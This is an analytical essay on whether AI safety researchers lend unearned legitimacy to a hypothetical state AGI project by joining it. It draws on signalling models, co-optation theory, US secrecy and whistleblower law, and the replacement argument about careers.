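# Whether safety researchers legitimise a state AGI project by joining it

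## The decision and the argument against joining

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the attempt to build it. In a state AGI project, a national government would run the attempt itself or control it directly. It would need chips, electricity and engineers, and it would have good reason to want safety researchers, whose professional reputations rest on studying how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

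Safety researchers who join a state AGI project might make it safer. But people who cannot inspect the project may well judge it by who works there, so the researchers' reputations can make it seem more trustworthy or acceptable, whether or not it deserves to. This effect is called legitimation. Some people in AI safety conclude that respected researchers should stay out. They argue that joining would mislead the public and weaken outside opposition, meaning the critics, campaigners, legislators and scientists who try to stop or limit the project without working for it. The usual reply, known as the replacement argument, is that if a cautious person refuses a post, a less cautious one will fill it. Scientists have faced this kind of choice before, most visibly in the mid-1980s, when thousands pledged to take no money for President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

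### How a state project would differ from a company

A state AGI project is likely to be secret, but it doesn't have to be. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) compares two American precedents, the Manhattan Project, which was secret and led by the military, and the Apollo programme, which was public and led by civilians. If a government classified its AGI project, outsiders would learn much less about it than they do about companies' work. An engineer who leaves a company and talks may be in breach of contract, but one who leaves a classified programme and talks may go to prison. Outsiders can also test the models that companies sell, whereas a classified project could keep its best model to itself.

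The head of a state project also answers to a minister or a president, whereas a chief executive answers to a board, investors and customers who can leave. The minister or president may be thinking mainly about a rival country, and can overrule a researcher on whether a model is safe enough to run.

The state also has public authority. It can compel suppliers, it writes the rules that would bind its own project, and it acts in the name of its citizens. Critics of a state project must ask the government to restrain itself rather than a company, and an elected government can answer that it has a mandate from voters.

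Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest treatment of what would happen if Western AGI work merged into one project tied to the American government. Forethought's researchers guess that the merger would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they call the piece a rough note and are very unsure. One mechanism they describe, which bears directly on safety researchers, is that without competing projects, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Officials could write checks and balances into the project's design, but they could drop them later because these would be a matter of policy. The point about expertise is strongest if the state absorbs the whole field, since a government laboratory that worked alongside the existing companies would leave plenty of qualified people outside it.

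### Where things stand in December 2026

The idea has had official backing in Washington since November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members of the bipartisan advisory body approved, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much more demanding standard. The specific steps they proposed, neither of which concerns safety, were multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the top priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to put a project's orders ahead of others. The Reuters journalists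 Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission stressed partnership with private firms and gave no specific investment strategy. Even this proposal, then, left open how far officials would control the work rather than simply pay for it.

Congress has created no such programme. The closest in rhetoric is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, but the planned work is narrower than that comparison suggests. The Department of Energy is to join federal datasets and the national laboratories' supercomputers into one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order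 does not use the term AGI.

After a year, the mission had about 15 federal agencies, which had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The contributors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. So the government is using the companies' models rather than building a rival to them. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's November draft capped the department's Genesis work at about $468 million. On Chessen and Martell's figures, that cap is under half a percent of the annual cost of a Manhattan-scale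 effort.

The term "Super Intelligence" can be misleading in US federal documents, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for this reason, and concerns a cohort of 297 science projects.

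On the same day as the renaming order, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies have until the end of 2026 to set up the teams and hire the auditors, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a later meeting between the companies and the government.

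Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It coordinates federal policy, and its members have 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. It will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator. The other members that Eastern Eye names are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office, none of them a safety researcher.

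The decision about joining is hypothetical for now, because no national government is publicly known to run its own laboratory aimed at AGI. A secret one could exist. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is one borderline case. It has state backing and a stated interest in general AI, but it is a research institute, not a national crash programme.

Safety researchers may become part of a state AGI project without being offered a new job, if the government takes a stake in the company they already work for. In June 2026, the president said that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The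 United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and argues that both replace competition and experiment with political decisions. From the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

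Under hard nationalisation, safety researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI would become employees of a state AGI project without applying, and would then have to choose whether to stay. That changes the argument somewhat, since outsiders are less likely to notice a researcher who keeps her job than one who leaves a university to join.

The companies' leaders have meanwhile asked the state to be a stronger regulator of AI rather than to build it. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require audits and suggested that the government have the power to block training runs or releases. Amodei had first appealed in September, and eleven weeks later there were no new laws.

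### Two meanings of legitimacy

People who say that a safety researcher would "legitimise" a state project can mean two things. A project is legitimate in what political philosophers call the normative sense if it has a right to go ahead: a proper authority approved it, it respects the people it puts at risk, and its safeguards are good enough. It is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the public believes it is acceptable. Max Weber's sociology is the classic source for the descriptive sense.

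The argument against joining is about how a famous researcher's name affects people's beliefs about whether a project has a right to go ahead. Hiring her does not by itself strengthen that right, though her work might if it improves the safeguards.

If a project deserves trust and already has it, her joining changes little. A project may also deserve trust but lack it. Chessen and Martell think this happened to nuclear power in the United States. They count eleven deaths in seventy years, yet the industry lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. A respected recruit who reassures people about such a project is correcting an error. Her joining is dangerous when people trust a project whose safeguards don't justify that trust, and she causes or prolongs their mistake.

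So the argument depends on first judging that the project is, or probably will be, worse than it looks. If the work is secret, a researcher may be unable to judge this from outside. She would know best after joining, but by then her name would already have helped legitimise the project.

Chessen and Martell also unintentionally give a reason to think that a state project would seek this kind of help. They treat public trust as necessary for an AGI programme to succeed, and they expect a secret, military, centralised programme to arouse suspicion. Their remedy is openness. A government that wanted both secrecy and trust would have to gain trust by other means, such as recruiting well-known safety researchers.

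### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case against joining runs as follows.

1. Signal: outsiders read a respected safety researcher's joining as a sign that the project is safe, or safe enough.
2. Support: this impression raises support for the project or lowers the scrutiny it receives.
3. Opposition: outside opposition weakens, because some would-be opponents change their minds and because the project has hired some of the ablest critics.
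4. Balance: the harm from all this exceeds the good that the researcher does inside.

If all four claims hold, the researcher should refuse to join. But not every claim depends on the one before it. A critic who accepts a secrecy agreement falls silent even if nobody outside notices that she joined, so the loss of critics can do damage even when joining sends no signal.

There are several reasons to doubt the signal. Few voters could name a safety researcher, and those who can might draw the opposite conclusion, that the project is hiring experts in catastrophe because it expects a catastrophe. Audiences can also be cynical about safety talk. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", and Ackerman writes that many people suspect AI companies of forecasting doom to inflate their own value. But Sacks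 and Ackerman were writing about companies with fortunes at stake, and a scientist on a government salary is harder to accuse of such motives. The audience that matters may also be a small group of legislative staff, science journalists and other researchers, who do know safety researchers by name.

Others accept that joining sends a signal but deny that it affects support. They argue that officials who fear losing a race will pay for the project whoever works on it, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If that fear determines the budget, a researcher's reputation makes almost no difference. The Genesis budget gives some reason to doubt this, because Congress did refuse the money. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress, and respected colleagues are useful to a director who has to ask legislators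 for funds every year.

Former insiders can be the opposition's best witnesses. A researcher who joins, sees the safeguards and leaves in protest may help the critics more than one who never joined. This reply depends on her being able to talk afterwards.

The replacement argument is a denial of the claim about balance, and some simple algebra shows what its defenders need. Let *p* be the chance that the project goes ahead without the researcher, and *d* the chance that it ends in disaster if it does. Her name raises *p* by Δ*p*. Her work lowers *d* by Δ*d*, after subtracting what a replacement would have achieved and whatever is lost through weaker outside scrutiny. The risk of disaster is *pd* if she refuses and (*p* + Δ*p*)(*d* − Δ*d*) if she joins. Joining therefore raises the risk when

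Δ*p* / (*p* + Δ*p*) > Δ*d* / *d*.

To break even, the researcher must remove a fraction of the danger equal to the share of the project's chance of happening that she contributes. In an invented example, if the project has an even chance of going ahead and her name adds one percentage point, she must cut the danger by about 2 percent. If the project is 95 percent certain and her name adds a tenth of a point, a cut of about 0.1 percent is enough. This leaves out the benefits of AGI and the risk from whoever builds it if the state does not. Still, it shows why the argument against joining seems much weaker to people who think a state project is inevitable than to those who think it can be stopped.

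There is also a tension in the replacement argument, because a competent stranger may be able to do most of a famous researcher's work but cannot lend the project her reputation. The more replaceable her labour is, the larger the share of what she actually contributes that comes from her reputation.

The considerations so far all concern consequences. A researcher might decide that joining is the best option available and still believe that she does wrong by joining. Philosophers call this dirty hands.

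### From companies to the state

People first made the argument about companies. In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob posted *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. She modelled the term on greenwashing. A company safety-washes when it leads people to believe falsely that it or its products are safe, or that safety is its priority. Hiring safety staff is one way to create that impression, even if the staff take no part in any deception.

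The dispute sharpened in July 2024, when Raymond Arnold argued in a forum post that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, should remove OpenAI from its job board. He cited the company's conduct, including the restrictive agreements it had pressed on departing employees and its failure to provide promised computing power for safety research. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours had by then cut its OpenAI listings to safety and security roles, which it kept because a person in them might do good. This was a small example of the disagreement about signal and balance, as readers could draw their own conclusions from a listing whatever Barnes meant by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later raised the worry about legitimation in relation to his own move to Anthropic.

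Parts of the argument are stronger when the employer is a state. A government, unlike OpenAI, can claim that the public has authorised its work, and a respected researcher who joins appears to confirm that claim. Opponents of a national project also risk looking disloyal, which critics of OpenAI do not, and that risk grows when scientists who used to share their doubts have joined it.

The case for joining gets somewhat stronger too if a government has made up its mind and can override everyone else, because a safety researcher may then have influence only from the inside. Joining also fits a respectable tradition of public service, in which experts work for elected governments even when they dislike the policies, because the alternative is a government without experts.

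The largest difference is what happens if she turns out to be wrong about the project. In 2024, critics of OpenAI could listen to former employees, some of whom publicly explained why they had resigned. A researcher in a classified programme can resign, but she may be unable to say what she saw there, and people outside would have to guess whether she left over the safeguards or for unrelated reasons.

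## What joining tells outsiders: models of signalling and co-optation

Outsiders can reasonably treat a safety researcher's decision to join as evidence about the project. How much they can learn from it depends on why she joined, and they can easily misjudge her reasons.

### Reading her decision with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. To apply it here, an observer needs to estimate how likely the project was to be adequately safe before the news, how likely the researcher would be to join if it were safe, and how likely she would be to join if it were not. The new belief is then

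P(safe | joins) = P(joins | safe) × P(safe) / [P(joins | safe) × P(safe) + P(joins | unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that the project is adequately safe at 0.30. A cautious researcher would join with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is not. The probability that the project is safe and she joins is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the total probability that she joins is 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. If she joins, the observer's belief that the project is safe should rise to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

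Now suppose she would also join an unsafe project to limit the harm, so the probability of her joining one rises from 0.2 to 0.7. News that she has joined should then raise the observer's belief only to 0.33. An enthusiast who joins nearly any AI project has about the same effect.

| Who is deciding | Chance of joining if safe | Chance of joining if unsafe | Belief if she joins | Belief if she refuses |
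|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious researcher who mostly avoids unsafe projects | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Cautious researcher who also joins to limit harm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

How much a researcher's joining reassures outsiders depends on the ratio between her chance of joining a safe project and her chance of joining an unsafe one. The selective researcher is four times as likely to join a safe project as an unsafe one, whereas for the enthusiast the two chances are nearly equal. The most cautious people therefore legitimise a project most when they join it, because outsiders expect them to stay away from dangerous projects. But caution has this effect only if it makes a researcher selective. A researcher who worries a great deal but would join regardless should reassure outsiders no more than the enthusiast does.

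False trust arises when the public assumes that a researcher is selective but she has joined to limit harm. The public then puts the probability that the project is safe at 0.63 when it should be 0.33, although nobody has lied. Researchers who accept the replacement argument are especially likely to cause this mistake, because the argument gives them a reason to join unsafe projects. Outsiders should therefore infer very little from their joining, but may still judge them by reputations formed when people expected them to refuse.

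Observers who understand the researcher's motives and see all her decisions are not misled on average. In the first row of the table, she joins 38 percent of the time and refuses 62 percent, and the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those frequencies, average to the original 0.30. So the claim that joining creates unearned trust requires that observers get something wrong or see only some of her decisions.

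They may also overestimate what she knew. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 hold only if she can tell a safe project from an unsafe one before she accepts, which is doubtful if the work is classified. Suppose she judges correctly only 60 percent of the time after the recruiters' briefing, and acts on her judgement with the same probabilities as before. Her chance of joining is then 0.56 if the project is safe and 0.44 if it is unsafe, and the observer's belief that it is safe should rise only to 0.35.

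Observers are more likely to miss refusals than acceptances. A refusal by the selective researcher should reduce belief in the project's safety to 0.10, but a government has no reason to announce that she turned it down, and she may be unable to mention an approach about secret work. A government can also keep asking until somebody agrees. If it approaches ten selective researchers who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 0.89 even if the project is unsafe, and close to 1 if it is safe. Someone who learns that at least one accepted, and knows there were ten offers but not how many were refused, should therefore raise their belief only to 0.32. Someone who hears about one researcher accepting, and doesn't know about the other offers, will raise it to 0.63. Real researchers talk to one another and don't decide independently, so the example overstates the effect. Still,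 it shows that public pledges of refusal can inform outsiders by letting them count the people who said no.

All this concerns what her decision to join reveals about the project as she found it. Her work may also make the project safer, and an observer can reasonably give some credit for that. But how much should depend on her influence, which is hard to judge from a job announcement.

### Why a sceptic's approval persuades

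*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) is the formal source for against-type endorsement, meaning support from someone expected to object. It models how a rational leader should use imperfect advice, and shows that under certain reasonable conditions he should favour advice biased towards his existing view, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself. This is rational, though it can look like self-deception, because the leader knows which way the adviser leans. If an adviser who nearly always favours military action advises against it, the leader can infer that something is badly wrong with the plan. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that such unexpected advice gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser cannot.

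The same reasoning works in reverse for a sceptical public, which learns most when a fellow sceptic says yes. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model to a leader who must win over parliament or the voters. In their version, the project has an unknown benefit ε, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*. Each person adds a known bias for or against the project: *p* for the leader, *m* for the median voter, whose vote decides the outcome, and *a* for the adviser. Only the adviser learns ε, and she recommends the project if *a* + ε is at least zero. Voters who hear a yes can infer that ε is somewhere between −*a* and *t*. They therefore expect a benefit of (*t* − *a*)/2, and the median voter approves if

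*m* + (*t* − *a*)/2 ≥ 0.

The lower *a* is, the more her yes raises the benefit the voter expects. For example, if *t* is 10 and the median voter has a bias of −6, a yes from an enthusiast with a bias of +4 leads the voter to expect a benefit of 3, which is too small to offset the voter's bias. A yes from a sceptic with a bias of −4 leads the voter to expect a benefit of 7, and the project passes.

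The sceptic's approval is more persuasive but harder to get, because the sceptic says yes only 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the enthusiast. A leader who favours the project will therefore want an adviser who is just sceptical enough to win the vote. If the leader knew the voter's bias exactly, the best choice in this example would be an adviser at −2. In the full model the leader is unsure of the voter's bias, and greater uncertainty shifts the choice towards a more favourable adviser. So the fiercest critic would legitimise a state AGI project most by joining, but a government that follows this logic would rather recruit a respected moderate.

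The equations also imply that a sceptic whose approval would persuade the public can fail to dissuade her own employer. Suppose the leader has a bias of +4 and the sceptic, at −4, says no. The leader then expects ε to be −3, which leaves a net benefit of 1, so he would still like to go ahead. This does no damage in Letterie and Swank's model, because parliament also hears her objection and blocks the project, but in a classified project parliament might never hear it.

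A minister may hire a sceptic to get honest advice. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) studied advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start from different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has more reason to gather evidence, though she also discloses less of what she finds. They conclude that the decision-maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. A minister might thus hire the same researcher whether he wanted honest warnings or only a reassuring name, so outsiders would learn little about him from the choice.

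These models fit a researcher's decision only loosely. The adviser in Letterie and Swank's model gives a recommendation and cares only about whether the project goes ahead, whereas a researcher takes a job, perhaps for the salary, the computing power or the chance to limit harm. The model's voters also know the adviser's bias exactly and update their beliefs without error. Experiments on endorsement can test whether real audiences respond this way.

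### Whether a statement of reasons corrects the signal

She could try to prevent the misunderstanding by explaining publicly why she joined, as Joe Carlsmith did when he moved to Anthropic. In the first example, she needs to persuade observers that she would have joined an unsafe project too. If they hear and accept this, their belief that the project is safe falls from 0.63 to 0.33, and nearly all the false trust disappears.

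But many people won't read her explanation. If one observer in five does and the rest see only the news of her appointment, the average belief across all observers is still 0.57. The government will keep using her name in speeches and budget hearings long after most people have forgotten what she wrote, and officials have no reason to quote her reservations. Her statement is likely to work best with the small audience that follows the subject closely.

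Her statement must also be one that a researcher who trusted the project would not make. Researchers who trust the project and researchers who don't could both write "I have serious concerns and hope to contribute", so it should hardly change a careful reader's beliefs. Only those who don't trust it would write "I think this project is unsafe and should stop, and I am joining because it will not stop". A government may refuse to hire someone who intends to publish the second statement, or make a softer version a condition of the job. Outsiders will therefore tend to see mild statements, which do the least to correct their beliefs.

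Even a frank statement can raise trust, because observers may admire a project that lets its staff criticise it. Suppose they accept her explanation and think a safe project would permit such a statement with probability 0.6 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Their belief that the project is safe then rises from 0.33 to 0.49. This inference is sound if unsafe projects are less tolerant of criticism, but mistaken if they allow some criticism just as readily because they have noticed that it makes a good impression.

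Researchers have also seen negative information about a candidate strengthen voters' favourable opinions of that candidate. Some took this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes situations in which it can arise in a model of rational voters. Something similar could happen if supporters of a national AGI project distrusted the safety community and took its members' doubts as a recommendation.

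A researcher can make her resignation more informative by saying publicly, in advance, what would make her leave, such as the project running its largest model without an outside audit. Outsiders could then take her resignation as a sign that this had happened, even if she could say nothing more about it. This works only if she is free to publish the condition and outsiders learn that she has left.

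### Co-optation and real power

A government may want critics on its staff for reasons that have little to do with what their joining signals. The classic account is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government created the authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region, and the authority's leaders promised to work through local institutions. Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

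He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people visible positions and some of the responsibility, but keeps control of the decisions. The authority did this with local farmers' associations, which helped to carry out its programmes and made them look like the community's own. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to a group strong enough to threaten it, often without admitting it publicly. The agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby gained this power over the authority's farm programme. They steered it towards better-off farmers, and the authority came into conflict with another federal agency that served poorer ones.

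*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter that builds on Selznick's concepts, describes co-optation as an invitation to share power that signals legitimacy while the established power stays in place. This fits formal co-optation, the kind that critics of a state AGI project have most reason to fear. A government could create a safety directorate, appoint a famous researcher to lead it and then overrule her whenever safety conflicted with speed. Outsiders could not tell from her title whether she had real power. They would need to know whether she could stop a training run, who could dismiss her, and whether she could go to legislators without her superior's permission.

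Selznick's case also gives some support to the argument for joining, since the people the authority brought in changed what it did. *Missing in Action* (2015), a later assessment of his work, emphasises his attention to how interest groups deflect organisations from their goals. Safety researchers might hope to deflect a state project from speed towards caution. But the colleges had their own money, staff across the region and friends in Congress, and kept all of these while working with the authority. A researcher brings a reputation and some scarce skills, and the project gets much of the benefit of her reputation as soon as it announces her appointment.

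A safety researcher's bargaining power is greatest before she accepts, and it depends partly on people who have no intention of joining. A government that faces strong outside opposition has a reason to offer her a veto or a guaranteed route to Congress. If the leading critics all join at once in return for verbal assurances, they weaken the opposition that made the government want them, and with it the government's reason to keep its word.

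### When only the joining is public

A government can announce a researcher's appointment to a classified project and keep secret everything she says afterwards. The public then sees her endorsement but may not hear her objections, as happened with some scientists in the nuclear programme.

Secrecy rules change how outsiders should interpret a researcher's silence. Suppose that after she joins an ordinary company, they put the probability that its work is safe at 0.63. If she finds the work unsafe, she will speak out within a year with probability 0.6, and otherwise with probability 0.05. After a year of silence, they should raise their estimate to 0.80. Now suppose she joins a classified project instead, where secrecy rules lower her probability of speaking out about unsafe work to 0.05. She is then equally likely to stay silent whether or not she finds the work unsafe, so their estimate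 should stay at 0.63. If they interpret her silence as they would at a company, they will trust the project more each year only because its rules keep her quiet.

American secrecy law makes this a realistic worry. Officials may classify information if its release could damage national security. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to avoid embarrassment. But a researcher who thinks they have broken that rule must challenge the decision through official channels and cannot lawfully declassify the material herself.

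A researcher with access to the most sensitive intelligence also signs an agreement to submit relevant writing for prepublication review, in which officials check it for secrets. The duty continues after she leaves. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed the government to take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon, which he had published without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book revealed classified information. Review would make it hard for her to publish a detailed account of why she resigned.

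Whistleblower law gives researchers limited help because it mainly protects staff from retaliation. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants and protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, so a researcher could report a potential disaster that no law yet forbids. But the act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. For staff it covers, it protects classified disclosures only through authorised channels, such as an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within an agency. Under a separate 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, and later rules forbid reprisals against them for doing so. None of these laws protects a researcher who gives classified evidence to a newspaper.

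A researcher's legal position would depend on where the government put the project. The 1989 act would cover many of the government's own employees if the project were in the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, but not if it were in the National Security Agency.

Congress has been working on whistleblower protections specific to AI, but they are designed for company staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections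 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, regard these proposals as a strong start. They note that private-sector workers now have only a patchwork of protections, most of which cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. But they object that the proposals would void a secrecy agreement only after someone had spoken, and so would do little for a person still deciding whether to take the risk. Employees stay silent under unenforceable agreements because they don't know that no court would enforce them. In an earlier analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the Senate bill could leave out the outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

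The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, has a section against retaliation. The draft was later split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

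California's existing law, SB 53, protects safety warnings only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers. The law also regulates private developers, so it would do little to protect federal staff.

Some testing of companies' models is already becoming secret. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an executive order that month directed agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. A safety researcher who helped design those tests could make them more credible by being publicly associated with them, yet be unable to disclose that a model had failed.

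Better protection against retaliation would not entirely solve this problem in a state AGI project. The proposed AI laws are most useful to someone who warns the government about a company, but here the government would be the researcher's employer. If she reported a danger to an intelligence committee, its members might cut the budget or demand changes. That could matter more than any newspaper story, but the public might still know only that she had joined.

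## Who does the work if cautious researchers refuse

The replacement argument depends on comparing what a cautious researcher would do in a post with what her substitute would do there.

### The argument at its strongest

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that the difference someone makes by taking a job depends on what their replacement would have done. He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so she saves one extra life a week by taking it, not ten. The same reasoning applies to harm. A trader who speculates in wheat may make food prices more volatile for the poor, but she reduces the harm by taking the job if she avoids the most damaging trades and her replacement would have made them. Most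 of the paper defends lucrative careers for people who give their earnings away, but MacAskill notes that this argument about reducing harm holds whether or not the trader donates. It therefore also applies to a researcher who can offer influence rather than money.

Officials running a state AGI project will have a budget and a deadline, so they will want to fill safety posts quickly. If cautious researchers refuse, the people who still want the jobs will tend to be those who worry least about catastrophe. Bernard Williams gives a similar example, in which a chemist is reluctant to take a job in weapons research but a keener rival will take it if he refuses. A less cautious researcher may run fewer tests, accept weaker results and give in sooner to an impatient minister.

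Refusals may also change how the rest of the staff think. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared groups to a cloud of atoms that physicists cool by letting the fastest ones escape. The escaping atoms carry away more than their share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Similarly, moderates tend to be the first to leave a group under strain. The remaining members then argue only with one another, and the group's typical view becomes more extreme.

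Suppose ten senior staff estimate the chance that the next training run will end in catastrophe. Eight say 1 percent and two say 20 percent, for an average of 4.8 percent. If the two worried researchers refuse to join and the government hires two people who say 1 percent in their place, the average is 1 percent. A director who would pause the run if the average reached 3 percent would then go ahead with it.

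Yudkowsky relied on anecdotes, such as one about a mailing list that moved sharply to the left after a small faction insulted its libertarians until most of them quit. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), had already described something similar in Nigeria's railways and in state schools. Managers could ignore the loss of dissatisfied customers, and once those who cared most about quality had gone, few people remained to complain effectively.

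James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an article for The Atlantic, describes a case from government. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. The department's Far Eastern bureau had lost its best China experts in the McCarthy-era purges, and he found that the remaining officials were generally committed to one hard line. The case suggests how a government office behaves without moderates, though it doesn't show that moderates leave first, because politicians had driven those experts out.

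An outspoken safety researcher might have influence beyond her own vote by making it easier for engineers to admit smaller doubts. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that something similar happens on internet forums, where a member who disagrees with everything makes milder objectors look less isolated.

But evaporative cooling can also affect the outside opposition. If the most moderate critics take government jobs, even to moderate the project, those left outside will be more radical on average, and officials will find them easier to dismiss. Hirschman quoted a similar complaint from an advocate of black power in the 1960s, who said that integration took the most promising individuals from the group and weakened its collective thrust.

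### What the argument assumes about the post

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, helped to popularise this reasoning and later played it down. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it says that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable, and suggests that applicants ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Few people have deep experience of testing advanced AI for dangerous behaviour, so the second-best candidate for a senior safety post could be much worse than the best.

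Whether a shortage of qualified people strengthens the case for refusing depends on the job. An engineer can delay the project by refusing if it cannot train its largest model without her. A safety researcher can rarely do this, because the government can leave her post empty and train the model anyway. If nobody else is good enough to replace her, her refusal does more harm because the safety work goes undone, unless a law or a minister requires a qualified person's approval before each training run.

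The replacement argument for joining also requires a substitute who is good enough for the project to go ahead but enough worse than the cautious researcher for the difference in risk to matter. MacAskill used replaceability mainly to discount the good that people do in worthy jobs, because other applicants would do most of it anyway. A safety post is a worthy job, so the same discount applies.

Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that each appointment sets off a chain of others, so comparing the researcher with one substitute is also too simple. If she refuses, the government might hire somebody from Anthropic's safety staff, Anthropic might replace him with a university researcher, and the university would then have a post to fill. Her refusal could therefore weaken safety work in several places. That has to be weighed against whatever she does instead,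 which might be valuable if she becomes an independent auditor or advises a congressional committee.

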